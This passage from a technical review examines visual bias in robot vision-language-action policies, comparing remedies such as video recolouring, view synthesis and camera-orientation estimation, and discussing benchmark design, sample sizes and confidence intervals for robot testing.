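A policy reaches this limit if it always succeeds from some views and always fails from the rest. The limit is 89% when average success is 55.6%, and 28% when average success is 92.8%. A policy with 92.8% average success could still fail every time from a few views.

### Recolouring old demonstrations

A simulator can replay a movement with a differently coloured block, but changing a video of a real robot is harder. *ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes similar changes to real videos with a video generator. A VLM describes the recorded scene and changes one detail of the description, such as the colour of a bowl. The generator then redraws the whole video to match, guided by the outlines in each original frame. The VLM also updates the instruction, while the recorded actions stay the same.

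Kim and colleagues tested this on two real robots. For the first, they recorded 43 demonstrations with a red cube and made one recoloured version of each with a blue cube. For the second, they recorded 100 demonstrations of four tasks, all with black objects, and made seven recoloured versions of each. The table compares OpenVLA-OFT trained on the recordings alone with the same model trained on the recordings and the recoloured versions.

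| Test | Recordings only | With redrawn videos |
|---|---|---|
| First robot, red cube | 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| First robot, blue cube requested with a red one present | 0 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
| Second robot, black objects | 21 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Second robot, recoloured objects | 0 of 40 | 19 of 40 |

The second robot is the better test of visual bias because colour was irrelevant to its tasks. The gap in success between black and recoloured objects shrank from 52.5 points to 10, and average success rose.

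However, the redrawn videos already contained the colours used in the test. The experiment shows that generated videos can replace new recordings for colours that researchers plan for, but it doesn't test a colour missing from both the recorded and generated videos. The published scores also combine results for the new colours, so they could hide a remaining weakness with one of them, such as white.

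The first robot had to choose between two cubes, so colour mattered. If Kim and colleagues had made the cube blue but left "red cube" in the instruction, they might have taught the policy to accept either colour. Changing the instruction to match the image lets the policy keep using colour when the instruction calls for it. The fall from 14 to 10 successes with the red cube could easily be due to chance.

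Redrawing the videos had wider effects in simulation. On a sample of 2,395 LIBERO-Plus attempts, success rose from 82.3% to 85.5% overall and by 22.5 points under camera changes, although the method never deliberately moves the camera. Success under lighting changes didn't improve, and success with reworded instructions fell. Kim and colleagues suggest that seeing the same movement with many appearances makes a policy less dependent on superficial details. Another possibility is that the generator shifts some outlines slightly, which could act like a small camera movement.

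A policy trained only on the redrawn videos succeeded in 77.0% of standard LIBERO attempts, compared with 96.5% for one trained on an equal mixture of redrawn videos and real recordings, so the redrawn videos don't fully replace real ones.

Kim and colleagues didn't compare ReShoot with colour jitter, a simple technique that randomly shifts the colours of a whole image. They argue that jitter can't change one object's appearance or update the instruction to match, which is a good reason to expect ReShoot to work better for the first robot. But the second robot only had to ignore colour, so jitter might have achieved some of the same gain with much less work.

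### Redrawing the view from the old camera

Heo and colleagues compensate for a moved camera by changing the policy's input, without modifying the policy. Their system, AnyCamVLA, uses a view-synthesis network to estimate from the current images what the training camera would have seen. It requires the poses of both the training camera and the current one.

The table compares AnyCamVLA with retraining π0.5 on demonstrations rendered from many camera positions. It shows success rates in per cent across LIBERO's four groups of tasks for small, medium and large moves of the third-person camera. The largest moves reached 15 centimetres and 60 degrees. The last column gives the standard deviation across the three sizes of move, divided by the mean.

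| Version of π0.5 | Small | Medium | Large | Average | Standard deviation / mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.4 | 72.2 | 45.0 | 69.9 | 28% |
| Retrained on varied views | 87.6 | 87.9 | 86.2 | 87.2 | 1% |
| With AnyCamVLA | 96.4 | 94.8 | 92.5 | 94.5 | 2% |

Both remedies made success nearly equal across the three sizes of camera move, though individual camera positions may still differ. AnyCamVLA also achieved a higher average success rate. π0.5 performed worse from its original view as retraining on LIBERO's long tasks continued. Retraining on new views of only one task reduced its success from new views on the other nine tasks.

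AnyCamVLA also helped when the wrist camera moved, raising π0.5's success on the long tasks from 28.6% to 88.6%, compared with 83.1% for retraining. But a method that works for one camera may fail for another. GeoAwareVLA, a policy that uses features from a 3D vision model, averaged 86.1% success when the third-person camera moved and 5.2% when the wrist camera moved.

The redrawn images have to be good, because bad ones can be worse than no correction. With the third-person camera moved, π0.5 averaged 49.0% on the long tasks without correction and 88.6% with AnyCamVLA. It averaged only 31.7% with a simple method that treats the scene as flat, and 33.2% when the view-synthesis network hadn't yet been trained on simulated images.

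Heo and colleagues trained the network on images of 491 scenes for the simulated tests, but used an existing version for the real-robot tests with the third-person camera. Producing two images takes about 37 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card. The network can fail if the new view is too far from the old one or if something hides a large part of the scene.

These tests also left one familiar camera in place. In simulation, Heo and colleagues moved either the third-person camera or the wrist camera, but not both. On the real robot, they replaced one of the two original views, and AnyCamVLA kept success close to its usual level over ten attempts per task. If someone knocked both cameras out of position, the network would have less reliable information.

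### Estimating the camera's orientation

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, designed CamVLA for robots whose camera pose is unknown. One part of the network predicts how the gripper should move from the camera's point of view, such as 5 centimetres to the right. Another part estimates the camera's orientation relative to the robot. CamVLA then converts the movement into the robot's own directions:

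movement relative to the robot = *R* × movement relative to the camera

The matrix *R* represents the rotation between the two sets of directions. If the camera faces the robot from across the table, the camera's right is the robot's left, and *R* converts one to the other. The camera's position isn't in the equation because the network predicts a change in the gripper's position rather than a fixed point on the table.

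An error in the estimated rotation sends the gripper in a slightly wrong direction. When Li and colleagues moved cameras 15 degrees around a real robot, the average rotation error was 9.4 degrees. If the policy didn't correct it, an error of this size would leave the gripper about 1.6 centimetres off target after a 10-centimetre movement.

The table shows average success rates, in per cent, on five real tasks as the cameras moved around the robot.

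| Policy | 0° | 5° | 10° | 15° | Standard deviation / mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 39.3 | 16.0 | 41% |
| π0 with CamVLA | 79.0 | 68.0 | 55.3 | 29.3 | 32% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 64.7 | 52.0 | 35.7 | 14.7 | 45% |
| GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA | 80.7 | 72.3 | 53.0 | 33.0 | 31% |

CamVLA raised average success at every angle, but it did little to reduce the drop in success as the angle increased. Between 0 and 15 degrees, π0 lost 47 points without CamVLA and 50 with it, while GR00T N1.7 lost 50 without it and 48 with it. The ratio in the last column improved mainly because the average rose.

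In simulation, CamVLA similarly improved π0 at both new and familiar camera positions without making it much less sensitive to where the camera was. Li and colleagues trained policies with cameras every 15 degrees along a half-circle, then tested them from positions in between. CamVLA raised π0's success from 33.2% to 51.4% at these new views, and by about 18 points at the neighbouring training views. Across six ranges of new views, the standard deviation of success stayed at about 18% of the mean.

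CamVLA adds only about 1 millisecond to each prediction. It doesn't need the camera's pose when the robot is working, but its training data must include the true poses of several cameras. Li and colleagues left out the wrist camera, so their tests don't show whether CamVLA would help if that camera moved.

### Training for the same action from every view

Huang and colleagues trained π0.5 on pairs of images showing the same moment from the usual camera and a moved one, with the same recorded action for both. They also added a penalty when the policy's predictions for the two images differed.

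To see why this penalty helps, let *v*₀ and *v*ₚ be the predictions from the usual and moved cameras, and *u* the value that both should match. In π0.5, these are the corrections that gradually turn random noise into a movement. For a single number, the ordinary penalty is

½[(*v*₀ − *u*)² + (*v*ₚ − *u*)²] = (*m* − *u*)² + *d*²

where *m* is the mean of the two predictions and *d* is half the difference between them. If the correct value is 10, predictions of 12 and 12 give a penalty of 4. Predictions of 8 and 12 also give a penalty of 4, even though they depend on the camera. The extra term multiplies *d*² by about 2.8, which raises the second penalty to about 11 and leaves the first at 4. Training therefore pushes harder against errors that change with the view.

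Most of the improvement came from the paired images. With the wrist view hidden, ordinary training on the pairs raised success under LIBERO-Plus's camera changes from 16.8% to 79.8%, and adding the extra term raised it to 87.2%. The term also reduced the gap in success between the easiest and hardest types of camera change from 14.5 points to 8.7, without lowering success with the usual camera.

The extra term works only if the two images show the same state. When Huang and colleagues compared predictions from different states, success fell to 25.8%. This requirement rules out most existing datasets recorded with one camera, because separate recordings of a task don't show the same moments. On a real robot, several synchronised cameras have to film each demonstration. After training, the policy needs only one camera and no information about the camera's pose.

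In another simulated experiment, Huang and colleagues left part of the range of camera positions out of training. The extra term improved success when the camera moved further around the scene, further away or through a larger rotation than in training. But it lowered success from a higher camera angle, also left out of training, and from the usual camera.

The real-robot results are the clearest evidence that the extra term reduces camera bias. Huang and colleagues recorded demonstrations of three tasks with three cameras, then tested the policies from those camera positions and three new ones.

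| Training | Familiar camera positions | New camera positions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 of 90 | 48 of 90 |
| With the extra term | 79 of 90 | 67 of 90 |

The gap in success rate between familiar and new positions fell from about 36 percentage points to 13, while success from familiar positions hardly changed, so a general increase in skill can't explain the improvement. On the hardest task, taking headphones off a stand, the robot still succeeded in only 14 of 30 attempts from new positions, up from 5.

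Teaching a policy to act the same from every view could cause errors when the correct action depends on the view. If someone watching through the robot's camera asks for "the cup on the left", the correct cup can depend on where the camera is. Huang and colleagues also randomly altered the colours of each image separately, so the penalty may teach the policy to ignore small colour differences. Their tests vary the camera, so they don't measure whether the policy got worse at telling similar shades apart.

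### Where does a new view do the damage?

AnyCamVLA's results suggest that a policy's learned movements are still usable after a camera moves, as long as the policy receives a familiar image. On the long tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 92.4% of attempts from its original view and 49.0% after the third-person camera moved. Redrawing the original view raised success to 88.6%, recovering about 91% of the loss without changing the policy.

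*VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (December 2025) locates the damage in the network's spatial representations, its internal encoding of where things are. Huang and colleagues describe the study's remedy as a learned recalibration of those representations. AnyCamVLA's results are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, because a new input image changes every later step in the network.

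When CamVLA's training cameras were 45 degrees apart, it succeeded in 21.2% of attempts from new views. Giving it the exact camera orientation raised this only to 26.3%, far below the 52.3% it reached with exact orientations and training cameras 15 degrees apart. Errors in converting between the camera's directions and the robot's therefore can't explain most of the loss. Li and colleagues attribute it mainly to changes in the network's visual representations. But the wider spacing also reduced the number of training cameras from 13 to five, with 100 demonstrations per task from each, so the smaller training set could be part of the cause.

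If the damage lies in these representations, making them identical for every view may not be the best repair. Huang and colleagues found that training the network to predict matching movements across views worked, but training its internal features to match brought no reliable improvement. A network might need to represent a block differently for each camera view to reach for the same place.

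## What does visual bias mean for relying on a robot?

Anyone who puts a robot to work needs to know how often it will succeed with the objects, lighting and camera positions in their workplace. A benchmark average can be used to estimate this only if the benchmark's mix of conditions resembles the workplace's. When a policy has a visual bias, a different mix can change its success rate a lot.

### How the mix of conditions changes the average

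Suppose a warehouse robot picks up 95% of items in eight strong colours but only 40% of grey and white items. A test that weights all ten colours equally would give an average success rate of (8 × 95 + 2 × 40) / 10 = 84%. If grey and white items make up 60% of the stock, the robot's success rate in the warehouse will be 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 40 = 62%. The same policy would then fail on 38 items in every 100, rather than the 16 expected from the test.

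The mix can also change after the robot is installed, for example when a supplier switches to white packaging, so it's worth looking at the worst condition as well as the average. The robot's average can't fall below 40%, no matter how the proportions of these ten colours change.

Benchmark rankings also depend on the mix of tasks. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 policies on five groups of simulated tasks and ranked the policies by average success rate, with each group counting equally. In July 2026, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA ranked first with 8.8%, ahead of Spatial Forcing with 8.0%. Without the memory group, in which the robot has to remember something it saw earlier, Spatial Forcing would have led by 9.0% to 8.0%.

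OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra later led the same benchmark briefly. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, it had trouble with precise movements but did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. Another model might have ranked first if the benchmark had included a couple more tasks that needed precise movements.

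### When trying again doesn't help

A robot can often try again after a failure, but retrying helps less when the same conditions make it fail every time. If each attempt has an independent 70% chance of success, the robot will succeed with 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% of items within three attempts. If it always succeeds in 70% of conditions and always fails in the other 30%, it will still succeed with only 70% of items, however many times it tries.

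The warehouse robot falls between these extremes. With three independent attempts per item, it would pick up almost all the strongly coloured items and 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4% of the grey and white ones, or 87% of the stock overall. An engineer who knew only the 62% average would expect 1 − 0.38³ = 94.5%, so the robot would leave behind more than twice as many items as the engineer had planned for.

Even 87% may be too optimistic, because attempts at the same item are unlikely to be independent. If a white box blends into a white shelf from the robot's camera position, it will still blend in on the second attempt. The robot also has to detect a failure before it can retry, so if it brings the red cup when someone asked for the grey one, it may not try again.

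Predictable failures are at least easier to avoid than random ones. If the warehouse's inventory system records the colour of every item, it can send the colours that always fail to a person and leave the rest to the robot. If a policy instead fails at random 30% of the time, there is no way to tell in advance which items to send to a person. Sorting items this way works only if someone has already found the conditions in which the policy fails, and if something other than the policy's own vision can recognise them.

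### How many trials does each condition need?

Finding the bad conditions takes more attempts than most robot tests include. Suppose a robot picks up a grey block five times out of five. A Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities to give a range of true success rates that are compatible with such a result. For *n* successes in a row, the lower end of the 95% interval is the success rate *p* at which the whole run would have only a 2.5% chance of happening:

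*p*ⁿ = 0.025

| Result | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 48% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% |
| 36 of 36 | 90% |
| 72 of 72 | 95% |

A perfect score in five attempts is therefore compatible with a robot that fails about half the time. In its introduction to RoboLab, a simulated benchmark its researchers developed, NVIDIA says that a 90% success rate has an interval of 80.5% to 95.9% after 70 attempts and 88.0% to 91.8% after 1,030.

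Large biases take far fewer attempts to detect than small ones. If the warehouse robot succeeds with 19 of 20 red items and 8 of 20 grey ones, the confidence intervals are 75% to 100% and 19% to 64%, which don't overlap. For smaller differences, Yang and colleagues recommend at least 100 attempts per task in RoboLab. Even with 100 attempts per colour, the margin of error for the difference between two success rates near 50% is about 14 points, so a test could miss a 10-point gap between red and grey.

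Common practice falls well short of this. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reviewed 13 recent papers on VLAs and other learned policies on real robots. The papers typically reported 10 to 20 attempts per condition, and none gave confidence intervals.

When a robot is tested under many conditions, its worst result is partly bad luck. If a robot had a true success rate of 90% with all ten colours and made 20 attempts with each, it would have about a 76% chance of scoring 80% or lower with at least one colour. Luck can inflate RoboView-Bias's bias coefficient for a similar reason. The remedy is to test the worst colour again and judge it only on the new attempts.

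Testing for visual bias on a physical robot can take a long time. Twenty attempts with each of RoboView-Bias's 141 colours would be 2,820 attempts. At one per minute, that is 47 hours for a single policy, with one camera position and one kind of lighting.

### How RoboLab varies conditions and records failures

RoboLab's policies train on recordings from real robots, so they can't score well just by memorising the simulator. The main benchmark has 120 tasks under standard office-like conditions. A separate robustness test uses two simple tasks, in which the arm puts a banana, or a banana and a cube, into a bowl.

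To test robustness, Yang and colleagues varied the colour and brightness of the light and added a strong directional light that cast moving shadows. They also used ten backgrounds and four table textures, and moved the objects and cameras. With new backgrounds, π0.5 succeeded in 85% of attempts, π0-FAST in 70% and π0 in 25%. With new table textures, the success rates were 87.5%, 60% and 22.5%.

Yang and colleagues describe the effect of backgrounds and textures as minimal, with a loss of less than 5%. Readers can't check this from the results table because it has no row for the unchanged scene. The table also combines the results for all values of each factor, so π0.5's 87.5% success rate on textures could mean that it did equally well on all four, or that it always succeeded on three and failed half the time on the fourth.

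RoboLab has three ways to examine performance in more detail than a success rate provides. The first is partial credit, which distinguishes a robot that grasps the right object but drops it too early from one that never reaches it.

The second is a log of events such as grasping the wrong object, dropping an object or hitting something with the gripper. In NVIDIA's example, a robot had to put all the plastic bottles in a bin. It did, but it also put in an orange. The task counted as a success, but the log would show the mistake. Counting wrong grasps for each colour could reveal attribute pull that success rates miss.

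The third is a sensitivity analysis, which estimates the conditions under which successes tend to occur. Let θ be a condition, such as how far a camera has moved. By Bayes' rule,

*p*(θ | success) ∝ *p*(success | θ) × *p*(θ)

where *p*(θ) describes how often the test uses each condition. RoboLab corrects for uneven testing, so *p*(θ) is effectively constant and the curve on the left has the same shape as the success rate. For the wrist camera, the curve has a sharp peak near zero, which means that most successes happen when the camera has barely moved.

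The curve shows relative changes in success, not the success rate itself. A policy whose success falls from 90% to 45% as the camera moves would produce the same curve as one that falls from 20% to 10%. The camera's "distance" is the sum of its shift in metres and its turn in radians, so a shift of 10 centimetres counts the same as a turn of about 6 degrees, and the curve can't show whether shifting or turning the camera lowers success more.

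### Does a simulated bias predict a real one?

If simulated biases matched real ones, researchers could find the conditions in which a robot performs badly without days of physical tests. The evidence from earlier benchmarks is mixed. In THE COLOSSEUM, simulated results accounted for only about half the variation in real results when object colour, camera pose or table texture changed.

In Factor World, new camera positions and table textures were among the hardest changes both in simulation and on the real robot. The results for new backgrounds differed between the two, perhaps because the policies had different training data. A simulated test is a poor predictor of how a real robot will perform if the two policies were trained on different scenes.

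Yang and colleagues compared scores from RoboLab with those from RoboArena, a benchmark that ranks policies on real robots. The four policies tested in both ranked in the same order. Random rankings would match one time in 24, so the agreement is encouraging, but the sample is small and three of the four policies belong to the π family.

More importantly, a simulator can rank policies in the same order as real-world tests without reproducing their biases. A policy might succeed with 90% of red blocks and 50% of grey ones in simulation, but with 50% of red blocks and 90% of grey ones in reality. Its average would be 70% in both, so its rank could be the same, but someone relying on the simulation would avoid the wrong colour.

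RoboDojo's simulated and real-world rankings agree less well. It tested ten policies on simulated and real tasks, and the rank correlation between their overall scores in the two settings is about 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match. InternVLA-A1 came eighth in simulation but second on the real robots. Chen and colleagues deliberately used different tasks in the two settings, so the disagreement may come from the tasks as much as from the simulator. For the same reason, RoboDojo can't show whether a particular simulated bias carries over to real robots.

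Simulation is still useful for deciding what to test on a real robot. A team could run all 141 colours in a simulator, then test the physical arm on the few with the worst results and on the colours most common in its workplace. It should also test some colours the robot handled well in simulation, because the simulator may have missed a real weakness, such as glare from a glossy blue package.

### How general-purpose models control robots

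General-purpose AI models have begun to control robots without additional training on robot data. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can specify the exact positions a robot's gripper should move to, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Earlier language models usually gave high-level instructions to a separate robotics model. Astra pauses for seconds to compute its next movement, so it is too slow for most robot tasks.

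NVIDIA tested Astra on RoboLab's 120 tasks. It succeeded in 74.8% of attempts when it worked through a continuous session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in 66.3% when it controlled the robot more directly, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). The best specialised robot model on the leaderboard scored 51.0%. The Codex version cost about $36 per successful task. The direct version cost about $2, but each decision took an average of 18.6 seconds.

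Controlling a humanoid is harder. Anthropic found that a chat model with no robotics training could, on a good run, pick up a plate and set it on a stove, but frontier models still needed a pretrained policy to control a humanoid. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, introduced AA-Robotics-Sim, a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid. Each model writes code to direct the robot while a separate controller keeps it balanced (Laurente-Ticong, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*).

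A model can score high on these tests and still have substantial visual bias, depending on which visual conditions the tests vary and how they report the results.

| Test | Visual conditions that vary | Breakdown of results |
|---|---|---|
| RoboLab, main benchmark | None deliberately; standard background and lighting | Type of task and difficulty |
| RoboLab, robustness test | Lighting, background, table texture and camera pose | Visual factor |
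| RoboDojo, simulation | Background, lighting, clutter and target objects, all together | Standard and randomised scenes |
| RoboDojo, real robots | None; fixed lighting and cameras | Task and robot |
| PhAIL | None deliberately; fixed cameras | Object |
| AA-Robotics-Sim | Lighting, room layout and other details | Model and task |

Astra's 74.8% comes from RoboLab's main benchmark, so it is little evidence of how Astra would perform in dim light or with a moved camera. NVIDIA's leaderboard has separate scores for visual tasks, but these measure whether a policy can follow an instruction that mentions something visible, such as a colour or size, so a policy could score well on them and still fail whenever the lighting changed.

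#### RoboDojo

RoboDojo's randomised scenes have up to 25 extra objects, along with new backgrounds, lighting and target objects. π0.5's average score, which includes partial credit, fell from 20.9 out of 100 in standard scenes to 5.8 in randomised ones. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA's score fell from 22.0 to 1.6. Both models lost most of their score even though the training data included 100 recordings with varied backgrounds, lighting and clutter.

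We can't tell how much of the loss is due to visual bias, because a different target object may need a different grip, clutter can block the arm's path, and the purely visual changes all happen together.

The tests on real robots fix the lights and cameras so that every policy faces the same conditions. This makes comparisons fairer, but a policy could depend entirely on one camera position without losing points. Of the policies tested, π0.5 had the highest success rate, at 12.8%, while human operators controlling the same robots completed every task.

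#### PhAIL

PhAIL measures how quickly and reliably a real arm moves objects from one bin to another. Its May 2026 results cover four specialised policies and no general-purpose models. Arkhangelskiy reports results separately for wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries. These objects differ in shape, weight and stiffness as well as appearance, so a difference in results between them isn't evidence of visual bias.

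GR00T N1.6's completion rate changed by 22 percentage points depending on whether the camera and a bin were on the same side or opposite sides. This was more than the difference between GR00T and π0.5 that the benchmark was meant to measure. The change in setup isn't purely visual if the arm has to reach in a different direction, but a buyer who installs the camera on the other side could still see performance very different from the published score.

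PhAIL's method could also make tests of visual bias more sensitive. It records how long each successful placement takes and treats an unrecoverable failure as taking infinitely long. It then plots the share of placements completed within each length of time and measures the largest gap between two policies' curves. With 25 to 30 runs per object, each containing many placements, this revealed differences within two pairs of policies that success rates alone couldn't separate. Researchers could compare one policy's curves for red and grey blocks in the same way, which might show that it picks up both equally often but takes twice as long with grey.

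#### AA-Robotics-Sim

In AA-Robotics-Sim, each model gets five practice runs per task before being tested in unfamiliar scenes with different layouts and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of Astra, came first with 71.0 out of 100, including partial credit, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5.

GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts, but this average again covers large differences between tasks. Laurente-Ticong reports that it got full marks for warehouse navigation and excelled at the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks. If it completed all ten attempts at each of these four tasks, it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. No model put any laundry into the washing machine. These differences are between tasks, and grasping was a persistent problem, so they don't show that the models had trouble with perception.

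The control software can matter as much as the model. In a separate experiment on physical arms, a group called Robocurve gave Astra tools for adjusting the arm's speed and sending several commands at once. Astra had stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts without the tools, and did so in all 10 with them. The median time fell from 16.6 to 4 minutes. A test result therefore applies to a model together with its control software, and changing either could alter the measured bias.

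### What a useful test report would contain

A report on the warehouse robot could put most of the information a buyer needs in one table. In this invented example, the robot made 20 attempts with each colour.

| Colour | Training demonstrations | Share of stock | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of eight strong colours | 50 | 5% | 19 of 20 | 95% | 75–100% |
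| Grey | 0 | 30% | 8 of 20 | 40% | 19–64% |
| White | 0 | 30% | 8 of 20 | 40% | 19–64% |

If buyers have success rates for each condition, they can weight them by their own mix of stock to calculate the average they should expect. They can also see where the robot does worst and decide whether to send those items to a person. The intervals show how uncertain each rate is. Here the true rate for grey items could be below 20% or above 60%, and that difference might decide whether the robot is worth using for them.

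The number of training demonstrations helps predict how well the robot will handle a new colour. The robot does well with the colours it practised and badly with grey and white, which it didn't practise, so a buyer about to introduce brown packaging has reason to be cautious. If the developer retrains the robot on grey and white, the new test should include at least one colour still missing from the training data.

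Expected frequency also shows where more testing would help most. The forecast of 62% for this warehouse has a margin of about nine points, and nearly all of it comes from grey and white. Making 77 attempts with each of those and about six with each strong colour would reduce the margin to about five points with roughly the same 200 attempts. But six attempts are too few to reveal a moderate weakness with one of the strong colours, which would matter if the stock changed.

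The same kind of table works for lighting and camera pose, but some combinations need their own rows. If the warehouse restocks grey items at night, when its lights are dimmed, the robot will often handle grey items in dim light, and separate results for each condition may not predict how well it does. The buyer should also keep recording successes by condition after installation, because the stock, lighting and camera position can change from those in the test.
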